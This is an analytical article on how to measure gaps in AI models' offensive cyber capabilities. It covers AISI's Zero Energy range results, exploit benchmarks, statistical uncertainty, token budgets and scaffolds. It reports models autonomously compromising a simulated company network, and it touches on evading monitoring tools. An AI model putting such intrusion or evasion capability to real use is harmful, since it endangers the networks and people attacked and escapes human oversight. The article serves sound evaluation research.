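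An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by publishing the results for every scaffold, or by choosing the best scaffold on one set of challenges and reporting that scaffold's score on another set.

### Zero Energy: every completed run against none

The largest gap between these models comes from Zero Energy, the simulated network on which AISI tested them in late 2026. It imitates the IT systems of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI had expected it to stay difficult for much longer than it did.

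| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Leaving that run out seems fair, and counting it as a failure would still give GPT-6 Astra a 92% success rate. Constantin and EconoTimes both report that Sol failed every time, but neither gives the number of attempts, and two failures would be much weaker evidence than twelve.

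AISI also reported that both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools. It called this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it in its ranges before.

GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed a little over a third of the time that GPT-6 Astra did and about 40% of the money, though success rates don't distinguish the two models. Both cost roughly $10 or $11 an hour, so the newer model was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

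Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of the typical time, and cost an estimated $50. Many headlines used this fastest time, and some coverage compared it with the five months that people had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one, and does not show how long human attackers would take.

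The gap between Sol and either Astra model is 100 percentage points. The ratio of success rates and the odds ratio are both infinite because Sol never succeeded. Statisticians sometimes avoid this by adding half a success and half a failure to each model's record. The odds ratio would then be 625 if both models had made 12 attempts, but 121 if they had made five each, even though their success rates would be the same. The adjusted odds ratio mostly reflects the number of attempts, so it is better to give the raw counts here.

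### Which caveats affect the gap?

AISI published several caveats with the result. Most limit what it shows about real attacks, but only some could explain why the Astra models succeeded and Sol didn't.

The most important caveat to the gap is AISI's note that Sol might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different prompts. If Sol was making slow progress when it ran out of time, the models differ in speed as much as in ability, though the difference would still be large. GPT-6 Astra typically needed almost two days, so it might also have failed under a much shorter limit.

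All three models ran without their cyber safeguards, so refusals caused by those safeguards can't explain Sol's failures. The caveat mainly concerns the absolute result. The gap between the public versions could be quite different, especially because OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably than Sol.

Zero Energy has automated security controls, but nobody was watching the network and responding to attacks. This made the task easier for all three models, so it doesn't explain the gap. A security team might have made the gap smaller, though, because avoiding detection is the one area in which Irregular found almost no difference between Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Zero Energy didn't test whether the models could stay hidden from people. Irregular's evasion challenges use monitoring tools instead of human defenders, so they are only a rough guide to how the models would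 do against a security team.

A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but Thesis9 explains that they in effect started as attackers already inside the network. This seriously limits the absolute result, because the test didn't show that the Astra models could have broken in from outside.

If Sol had the same head start, it failed despite that help, so the error didn't put it at a disadvantage. But the error could still have helped to create the gap. If none of the models could have got in from outside, all three would have scored zero on a correctly configured range. The result is therefore best read as a gap in what the models can do once inside a network. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

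The range is smaller than most company networks, has no cloud systems or real users, and had no internet access during the tests. This gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through. All the models faced the same conditions, so these limits affect whether the result would carry over to a real company more than they affect which model did better.

All the runs also took place on one network. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes out of 12 show that it can reliably solve Zero Energy, but not how reliably it could attack other companies' networks. Sol may lack one skill that this network requires, and the gap could be much smaller on a different network. FrontierCyber is better evidence of how the models compare across tasks because it has 226 separate challenges, and Astra's lead there was large but far from total.

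AISI has so far tested only OpenAI models on Zero Energy, so the result can't be used to compare OpenAI with other companies.

### Checking for memorised answers

A newer model may also do better because the answers were in its training data. Many cyber tests use publicly known flaws, and published explanations of how to exploit them can end up in that data. Newer models usually have more recent training data, which is more likely to cover any given flaw. Memorisation can therefore widen the gap between two models as well as raise both scores.

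Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which is built on known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. In its launch announcement for the model, OpenAI describes the benchmark as saturated, or at its ceiling.

OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the answers, so it built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra got the engine to run code of Astra's choice much more often than Sol did, and used far fewer tokens. Astra also found and used two zero-days, which it can't have learned about from public reports.

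Astra scored 39.0% on the second test, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Since 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8, the score must be an average over several attempts or include partial credit. The article treats the drop from 100% to 39% as a measure of how much harder recent flaws are for the model. The drop may not all be due to memorisation, because the newer flaws may be more difficult in themselves and the two tests may count success differently.

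The better check is to compare the models on fresh flaws. OpenAI reports that the gap remains, so memorised answers to the original test can't account for all of Astra's lead. However, OpenAI was still developing Astra that summer, so its training data could include some reports from June. Astra's scores also come from the version available through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work, not the default version. If Sol ran with tighter restrictions, some of the difference could come from Sol refusing tasks.

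Memorisation is less of a problem for FrontierCyber because most of its challenges don't depend on published flaws. It includes some older software versions with known flaws, which Irregular labels separately. Zero Energy avoids the problem almost entirely. AISI had never used the range before and had planted no route through it, so the models had no published solution to remember.

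## Could the gap be chance?

A score has two sources of random error, the attempts and the choice of tasks, and an error bar may cover only one of them. If AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra a dozen more runs each on Zero Energy, the counts might change a little by luck. They might change much more if AISI built a second network and tested both models there.

### Attempts and tasks

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, put both sources into one formula. Suppose an evaluator draws M tasks at random from a larger population of tasks and gives a model N attempts at each. The variance of the model's average success rate is:

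$$\text{Var}(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right)$$

Here ρ is the model's true success rate on a task, τ² measures how much ρ varies across tasks, and 𝔼 is the average over tasks. More tasks shrink the whole expression, but more attempts shrink only the second term.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in which the true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. In that case, τ² is 1/12 and the average of ρ(1 − ρ) is 1/6. The table shows how precise the result would be with 100 runs. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is the typical size of the random error.

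| How the evaluator spends 100 runs | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 task, 100 attempts | 29 percentage points |
| 10 tasks, 10 attempts each | 10 |
| 100 tasks, 1 attempt each | 5 |

Even a million attempts at the single task would leave the standard error at 29 points.

A cyber range is a single task in this sense, so evaluators would learn very little about other networks from more runs on Zero Energy. They can't estimate how much results vary between networks from only one network. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) makes the same point about tests that draw all their problems from one source. The formula also assumes that evaluators pick tasks at random, which they don't do with cyber ranges.

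*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error on 100 coding tasks, with five runs per task for each of seven frontier models. The 95% error bars were between ±0.4 and ±1.9 points for run-to-run luck, and between ±3.3 and ±5.5 points for the choice of tasks. Cyberattack tasks may differ, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to vary less.

### Twelve out of twelve

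The usual 95% interval for a success rate p over n runs is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). It uses the normal approximation, which assumes that the random error follows a bell curve. For GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 12 runs can't rule out a lower success rate. For the two successes in ten runs that AISI first reported for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, the interval starts at −5%.

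The problem also occurs in less extreme cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true success rates. Even with 100 tasks, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer tasks. Miller recommends the normal approximation for tests with many questions, and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. Few dangerous-capability tests have close to that many.

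An exact interval avoids the approximation. A model with a true success rate of p has a p¹² chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. This chance is 2.5% when p is about 74%, so the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one because exact intervals tend to be too wide. The choice hardly matters here, since the lower limits of those two intervals are 76% and 75%.

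### Three out of ten against six out of ten

On The Last Ones, the earlier checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished three of its ten runs and the newer one finished six. The exact intervals for their success rates, 7–65% and 26–88%, overlap a great deal.

Fisher's exact test takes the nine successes in all 20 runs as fixed and calculates how likely each split would be if the checkpoints were equally good. There are 167,960 ways to place nine successes among 20 runs, and 62,120 of them give a split at least as uneven as six to three. The p-value is therefore 0.37, meaning that two equally good checkpoints would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. GPT-5.5 also finished three runs out of ten in AISI's later count, so its gap to the newer Mythos Preview has the same p-value.

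The checkpoints may still differ in ability, because ten runs of each were unlikely to detect a difference. By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant when p is below 0.05, which would have required nine successes from the newer checkpoint. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, a test of this size would find a significant gap only about one time in eight. For an 80% chance of finding it, AISI would need 40 to 50 runs of each checkpoint.

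A Bayesian calculation that treats every success rate as equally likely beforehand gives a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint is better at The Last Ones. The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which the earlier one had failed to do. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, an exact test on both ranges together gives a p-value of about 0.07. The improvement is therefore probably real, although the runs on The Last Ones don't establish it by themselves.

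### All against none

When one model always succeeds and the other always fails, a few runs are enough to make the gap statistically significant. Five successes in five attempts against none in five gives a p-value of 0.008, and four in four against none in four gives 0.03.

The published accounts of Zero Energy don't give Sol's number of attempts, so the table lists several possible numbers alongside GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes. The last column gives the upper end of the 95% interval for Sol's true success rate.

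| Sol's attempts, all failed | Fisher p-value | Sol's success rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 98% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 84% |
| 3 | 0.002 | 71% |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 52% |
| 12 | 0.0000007 | 26% |

Two failures would already be fairly strong evidence that the models differ on this range, but the gap could still be modest. Estimating its size precisely takes many more runs than showing that it exists.

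These p-values assume that the runs are independent. *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, by Buran and Čadek, found that repeated runs often vary more than this assumption allows, especially when models work as agents, and that standard methods substantially underestimate the uncertainty as a result. In the worst case, a single fault in the set-up could spoil all of Sol's runs, and 12 failures would then be little stronger evidence than one.

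### Comparing two models on the same tasks

When two models attempt the same tasks, an easy selection raises both scores and a hard one lowers both. Much of the luck in choosing tasks therefore cancels out of the gap between them. Miller recommends taking the difference between the models on each task and working out the error from those differences. With n tasks and scores s_A and s_B, the variance of the average gap is:

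$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}_A-\bar{s}_B) = \frac{\text{Var}(s_A)+\text{Var}(s_B)-2\,\text{Cov}(s_A,s_B)}{n}$$

The covariance is positive when both models tend to do badly on the same tasks, and this reduces the error. In Miller's example, where the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the formula reduces the variance by half, not by a third as Miller states. The same arithmetic mistake affects Miller's estimate that a test needs 969 questions to detect a three-point gap reliably. The correct figure for that example is about 730.

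In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3 ± 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7 ± 5.5. The gap is 3.6 points, with an error of ±7.2 if the two scores are treated as independent. The models' scores on individual tasks have a correlation of 0.42, and accounting for this narrows the error to about ±5.5. That is still larger than the gap, so the gap could easily be chance.

A gap can be statistically significant even when the error bars overlap. The error bars of Claude Fable 5.1 (46.5 ± 3.7) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (40.0 ± 4.3) overlap, but even without pairing, the gap is 6.5 ± 5.7 points, which excludes zero. The paired interval is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so Fable is very probably better. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends declaring a difference only when the intervals don't overlap. This rule is cautious because, for two equally precise, independent scores, it amounts to requiring a p-value below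 about 0.006.

In Irregular's FrontierCyber comparison, Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and Astra solved 86. A paired comparison needs results for each task, and Irregular published only totals, but the totals still limit how uncertain the 23-point gap can be. If Astra solved every challenge that Sol did, the 95% interval is about 18 to 28 points. If Astra solved none of them, the interval is about 14 to 32 points. Chance is not a plausible explanation in either case.

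### Attempts and tasks that come in clusters

An evaluator who gives a model ten attempts at each of ten tasks has 100 results, but they don't contain as much information as 100 independent ones. Attempts at the same task tend to turn out alike. Statisticians call such groups clusters and measure the loss with the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)\,r$$

Here m is the number of results in each cluster and r is the correlation between results in the same cluster. In Miller's case of evenly spread success rates, r is 1/3, so ten attempts at each of ten tasks give a design effect of 4. The 100 attempts provide only as much information as 25 independent ones, and an error bar that ignores the clusters is half as wide as it should be. The simplest fix is to average the attempts at each task first and calculate the error from the ten averages.

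Tasks can form clusters too. Qiu studied a set of school mathematics problems, many of which are variants of a shared template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. Clustering mattered far less for programming tasks from the same software project, where r was about 0.04, compared with 0.74 for the mathematics problems.

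Several FrontierCyber challenges may also involve the same product. If the challenges came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the interval for Astra's lead would be about 1.5 times as wide but still far from zero.

### Equal averages, opposite strengths

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* found no statistically significant overall difference between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but the two models are good at different tasks. Their scores differed by 40 points or more on 14 of the 100 tasks, with Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and Astra on six.

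Chance can't explain many of these differences. Each task score averages five runs, and on a typical task, random variation between runs would change the difference between the two models by only about seven points.

Vrdoljak and colleagues also found that Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. But Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus 5.5.

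The study covers ordinary programming, so it doesn't show that the two models' results would differ as much on cyberattacks. But an evaluator who used only one of those 14 tasks could have found either model far ahead, depending on the task, and the same could happen with a single cyber range. A reader who sees only an average would also not know that the model with the lower score is much better at some tasks.

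### The largest of many gaps

Suppose ten equally capable models each have a 50% chance of finishing a range, and an evaluator gives each model ten runs. On average, the highest-scoring model will finish 74% of its runs and the lowest-scoring 26%. A report comparing those two would show a 48-point gap between equally capable models.

Choosing among tests has the same effect. If a new model is truly ten points better than its predecessor on each of nine tests, and each measured gap has a standard error of ten points, the largest measured gap will average about 25 points. A headline based on that test would report an improvement about two and a half times as large as the real one, even if it quoted the measured scores accurately.

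Making many comparisons also increases the risk of false positives in significance tests. If an evaluator makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good models, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05. Vrdoljak and colleagues used the Holm correction, a standard remedy that multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If Sol had 12 attempts on Zero Energy, that result would still be significant after correcting for thousands of comparisons, but if it had two, correcting for five would be enough to raise the p-value above 0.05.

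A correction for multiple comparisons only works if the evaluator reports how many comparisons they made. It adjusts the p-value but does not shrink the reported gap. To estimate the gap fairly, an evaluator can choose the main comparison in advance, or rerun the most striking test and report only the new runs.

### Borrowing information between tasks

AISI's *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) handles small samples by estimating the success rates for all models and groups of tasks together. Each estimate uses some information from the others, so an extreme score based on a few runs moves towards the average. The paper recommends the method for groups with fewer than 20 results and argues that it needs no separate correction for multiple comparisons. This is reasonable if the analysis includes every test, but the method can't correct for tests that someone left out because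 the gap was uninteresting.

They treat two models as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, which seems too generous. A wide interval from a handful of runs can contain a narrow one from hundreds, and this may only mean that the model with fewer runs needs more testing.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods and finds that those that ignore clusters can produce false differences between models. The hierarchical Bayesian method gave the most stable estimates on a test of AI agents. The paper's code is part of the HiBayES package, so an outside comparison would be more convincing. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) still presents a mostly non-Bayesian toolkit for small tests, though it acknowledges that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence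 for Bayesian methods.

### When to stop testing

Evaluators can also create false gaps by checking results as they come in. If they test for significance at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as p falls below 0.05, two equally capable models will appear to differ about 14% of the time, instead of 5%. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues propose sequential tests, which are designed for repeated checks.

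AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool, optstop, that ends testing when the interval around a model's score is narrow enough or has stopped changing, regardless of which model is ahead. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57–97% with little effect on the scores. Those trials used 200 tasks with ten repeats each, and AISI expects smaller reductions for designs with fewer runs. The tool also prompts for more data when a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, because a dangerous-capability test may be meant to detect a single rare success.

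## How much of a gap depends on the computing budget and the agent software?

Evaluators choose when to end each attempt as well as how many attempts to allow. Most set a limit on tokens, turns, time or money. A model that has nearly finished when it hits the limit scores zero, just like a model that would never have finished. Part of the gap between two models may therefore come from where the evaluator set the limit.

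A fixed token limit affects long tasks most, because a model can run out of tokens before finishing them. For 211 software tasks and 78 capture-the-flag tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had needed with the time a skilled person would take. When a task takes a person ten times as long, a model typically needs five to ten times as many tokens, though individual tasks vary a lot. AISI's time horizons assume a limit of 2.5 million tokens, so they are probably too low.

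The share of failed attempts that run out of tokens depends on the test. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how attempts ended on several benchmarks outside cybersecurity when models were told whether each answer was right. On TerminalBench, which tests command-line work, 39% of failed attempts ran out of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, only about 1% did, and the rest ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. Running out of tokens doesn't prove that a larger budget would have helped, since the model may have been repeating itself without making progress. The study doesn't report how failed attempts ended on cyber tasks.

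The token limit hardly matters on easier tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which covers an international testing exercise, simulated different limits by counting only successes achieved within a given number of tokens. On the tasks that the two models could solve, mostly from a benchmark called Intercode, the vast majority of successes took fewer than 2.5 million tokens. One model solved more than half of the Intercode tasks with only 125,000 tokens.

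### Success as a function of tokens

McFadyen and colleagues studied this question in the most detail, using 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Not every model took every test. Models made five attempts per task, and on the five non-cyber benchmarks they made five attempts with feedback on their answers and five without. The last column shows how much the average score rose between the usual published limit and the study's own.

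| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Usual limit (tokens) | Study's limit | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI capture-the-flag tasks | 71 | 10 | – | 50 million | – |
| The Last Ones (cyber range) | 1 | 5 | – | 100 million | – |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 6 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 6 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 6 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
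| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 6 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 100 | 6 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gain from a larger budget depends heavily on the starting budget. AISI's summary of the research reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The table shows almost no gain on them because it starts from their usual limits, which are already high. On HealthBench, however, the models gained almost nothing from a budget more than 600 times the usual one.

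To see how success depends on the budget, McFadyen and colleagues plotted a curve. Let sᵢ be the final score of attempt i (1 for a success and 0 for a failure on most of the benchmarks), and let κᵢ be the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. With N attempts, the height of the curve at t tokens is:

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i\le t)$$

The last factor is 1 if the attempt reached its score within t tokens and 0 otherwise. S(t) is therefore the success rate the evaluators would have reported if they had stopped every attempt at t tokens.

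This is only true if the model would have worked the same way under a shorter limit. In a review of ways to measure the ability of AI agents, METR (2026) points out that people plan differently for a day's work than for a week's, and a model that knows its budget may do the same. If it does, one long run can give a different curve from a series of separate runs with different limits. METR is unsure how large this effect is in practice.

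### Which models were still improving at the limit?

McFadyen and colleagues tested for a plateau by measuring how much the curve rose over the last doubling of the budget. They expressed the rise as percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens:

$$g=\frac{S(\text{limit})-S(\text{limit}/2)}{\log_{10}2}$$

They counted a curve as level if g was below one point, meaning that it rose by less than about 0.3 points over the last doubling (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3).

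On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, though it took little improvement to count. Each model made five attempts at each of 71 tasks, so one success adds 0.28 percentage points, and two late successes out of 355 attempts were enough. The result shows that 50 million tokens didn't exhaust what any of the models could do, but some may have been improving very slowly.

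On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, had levelled off, probably because Sonnet 4.5 was stuck early in the attack and Mythos Preview was already completing most of it.

With five runs per model, a single extra step in one run would have counted as continued improvement. So if every run had the full budget, no run of either Mythos Preview or Sonnet 4.5 got any further after 50 million tokens. A larger budget would probably not have changed the gap between them much. But in April 2026, AISI had found that the earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, and expected it to improve further with more. The newer checkpoint may have reached its limit sooner, or five runs may have been too few to include a late success.

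Even 100 million tokens is not an especially large budget for some tasks. AISI mentions MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing software from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on it and made progress that earlier models could not.

### Why a small budget can hide a gap between generations

AISI and Irregular had already found signs of this in March 2026. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each organization ran some of its private cyber tests on models from before November 2025 and on models released that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both groups of models did better with larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more and kept improving for longer as the budget grew. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million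 to 50 million tokens.

Giving earlier models more tokens mostly made their failed attempts longer and more expensive. Their performance often levelled off quickly because they lost track of what they had done, couldn't recover from mistakes and planned badly over long tasks.

AISI found that each doubling of the computing budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If, in an invented example, an older model gains three points per doubling and a newer one gains seven, the gap between them grows by four points each time the budget doubles.

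| Token limit | Older model | Newer model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 30% | 36% | 6 |
| 10 million | 36% | 50% | 14 |
| 50 million | 43% | 66% | 23 |

Evaluators would report a small improvement if they stopped at 2.5 million tokens and a large one if they stopped at 50 million, and each result would be correct for the budget tested.

The data from McFadyen and colleagues support this pattern for cyber tasks. For each model, they measured how steeply the success rate rose with extra tokens once it had passed 5%. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the rank correlation between steepness and release date was 0.94, where 1 would mean that every newer model had a steeper rise than every older one. The correlation was only 0.07 on Humanity's Last Exam and −0.07 on HealthBench, so newer models don't make better use of extra tokens on every kind of task.

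Other researchers disagree about how to describe the trend. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that much of it occurs because larger tasks take more work, as they do for people. On this view, a more capable model can go further before extra tokens stop helping. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also finds that the largest useful budget has grown over time, but finds no consistent trend in the gain per token. This differs from the cyber results, though the difference may only reflect a different mix of tasks.

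A larger budget can also shrink a gap. On AISI's six longest narrow tasks, GPT-5.5 trailed Mythos Preview by one task with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and matched it once AISI removed the limit. When the stronger model already has the maximum score, extra tokens can raise only the weaker model's score.

The gap also depends on how the evaluator divides the budget. On the five non-cyber benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with the best of ten attempts, each with a tenth of the tokens. Splitting the budget tended to help older models more than newer ones, which narrows the gap between generations. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

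### Reach, efficiency and reliability

McFadyen and colleagues divide the gains between generations into reach (solving new tasks), efficiency (solving tasks with fewer tokens) and reliability (solving them more consistently). They count a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. They measure efficiency and reliability only on tasks within reach.

For each of the three, they fitted an equation of this form:

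$$y=\alpha+\beta_{\text{gen}}\,g+\beta_{\text{ease}}\,\pi+\beta_{\text{int}}\,g\,\pi$$

Here y is the outcome for one model on one task, and g is the model's release date, scaled so that the oldest and newest models are 1 apart. π measures how easy the task is, based on how often the models solved it, and is zero for a task of average difficulty. The coefficient β_gen is therefore the estimated difference between the oldest and newest models on a task of average difficulty. For the capture-the-flag tasks, the oldest model was OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and the newest was Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

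| | Outcome | β_gen | Newest model compared with oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Whether the model solves the task at least twice | +0.488 | About 49 percentage points more tasks within reach |
| Efficiency | Output tokens needed for a success (log₁₀) | −0.599 | About a quarter as many tokens |
| Reliability | Share of attempts that succeed | +0.218 | About 22 percentage points more successes on tasks within reach |

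All three improvements are statistically significant, but they come from a trend fitted through ten models, not from a direct comparison of o3 with Mythos Preview.

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress has come mainly from reach and reliability. This is a fair summary of their benchmarks as a whole, but it understates the efficiency gains in cybersecurity. The newest models needed about two-thirds as many output tokens as the oldest on TerminalBench and about four-fifths as many on SWE-Bench Pro, while the reduction on cyber tasks was fourfold.

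Newer models solve harder tasks, which take more tokens, and this could distort the efficiency figure. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation on the 27 tasks that all ten models could solve. The coefficient shrank to −0.396, meaning the newest model used about 40% as many tokens as the oldest.

The interaction coefficient, β_int, shows whether the gains were larger on easy or hard tasks. It is −0.760 for reach and −0.977 for reliability, so both improved most on hard tasks. For efficiency it is +0.766, which implies smaller savings on easier tasks, because the effect of a newer generation, −0.599 + 0.766π, moves towards zero as tasks get easier. The paper's appendix describes the savings as larger on easier tasks, but the smaller saving on the 27 tasks that every model could solve fits the equation.

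These categories overlap more than one would expect from their names. If a model's chance of solving a task rises from 30% to 60%, its chance of at least two successes in five attempts rises from 47% to 91%. The task will often seem newly within reach, although the model could already solve it and has only become more reliable. Because a task counts as within reach only if the model solves it at least twice in five attempts, measured reliability on such tasks is at least 40%, and a gain of 22 points is more than a third of the possible 60-point range.

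Separating the three helps to predict how a different budget would change a gap. If a newer model is only more efficient, which METR describes as the whole curve shifting to the left, the older one can catch up by using more tokens, and the gap closes as the budget grows. If the newer model can do things that the older one can't do at any budget, the gap will remain or grow. The cyber results show both kinds of improvement, so a small budget can exaggerate the part of the gap that comes from efficiency and hide the part that comes from new abilities.

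### Limits of the cyber data

McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's earlier cyber test results, which covered a different set of models from the main experiment and didn't follow exactly the same procedure. The Last Ones is also a single task, so the researchers left it out of the analysis of reach, efficiency and reliability.

The models in the cyber tests always learned whether they had completed the task, and there are no matching runs without this feedback, so these tests can't show whether newer models rely on it more or less than older ones do. In the main experiment, repeated answers raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam by 25 points with feedback and by only 9 without it, but feedback made no significant difference to eventual success on TerminalBench or FrontierMath. Feedback probably matters less for a capture-the-flag task than for an exam question, because a model can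 often recognise a flag when it finds one.

The efficiency figures also count only output tokens, while the budgets include everything a model reads. So a model that writes a quarter as much doesn't necessarily use a quarter of the budget or cost a quarter as much.

### How much does the agent software matter?

Evaluators often change the model and the scaffold together. In late 2025, Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reported a large improvement on difficult private challenges where success had been close to zero. It credited frontier models "augmented with improved agentic scaffolding", so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the models. In their joint work, AISI and Irregular also said they couldn't precisely separate the two effects. But newer models made better use of large budgets than older ones with the same type of scaffold, so the scaffold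 can't explain the whole difference.

METR tested the effect of the scaffold directly. It normally uses two general-purpose scaffolds, a simple loop called ReAct and a more elaborate one called Triframe, in which copies of the model suggest and rate possible actions before each step. Critics suspected that the AI companies' own coding agents would do much better. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) therefore ran Claude Opus 4.5 with Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 with OpenAI's Codex, and compared the results with those from METR's usual scaffolds.

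The companies' agents did no better than ReAct and Triframe. When METR repeatedly resampled its results at random, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result.

This comparison is reassuring, but it covers only two models, both from 2025, on software tasks, and it uses scaffolds that skilled developers had already worked on. AISI gained nearly 10 points on cyber tasks by deliberately improving one scaffold for two weeks, so the two findings don't conflict. Most established scaffolds may give similar results, while a poor one or one tuned to the test gives different ones.

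Using the same scaffold for every model can still favour one of them. In METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. METR gave each model the scaffold that suited it.

Small technical faults can also affect scores. METR's scoring code at first rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR found the error by reading through tasks on which the companies' agents had done unexpectedly badly, and it corrected the scores. An evaluator who skipped this check could have mistaken a formatting problem for a lack of ability.

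### Equal tokens, equal money, equal time or best effort

Evaluators have several ways to put two models on an equal footing, and each answers a different question.

| What the evaluator matches | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Which model gets further with the same amount of reading and writing? | A token can differ in length and price from one model to another |
| Money | What could an attacker with a given sum achieve? | Prices change |
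| Time | What could an attacker achieve before a deadline or before defenders respond? | Speed depends on the hardware and on how much work runs in parallel |
| Effort to find each model's best set-up | What could a skilled and determined user get out of each model? | Evaluators may try harder with one model than with another |

The measured gap can depend heavily on whether models are compared with equal tokens or equal money. AISI estimates that a full run of The Last Ones costs about 71 times as much with Claude Opus 4.6 as with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If equal tokens give each model one run, the money for that Opus run would pay for about 71 DeepSeek runs. A model that finishes one run in 50 on average would have a 2% chance of finishing a single run, but a 76% chance of finishing at least once in 71 independent runs.

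A time limit on Zero Energy could have made two tied models appear to differ, perhaps by a lot. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it in every run, with median times of 42.6 and 15.4 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, and this hadn't changed how the models worked, at least six of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs would still have succeeded, compared with at most five of GPT-6 Astra's 11. A limit of $200 per run would have had a similar effect.

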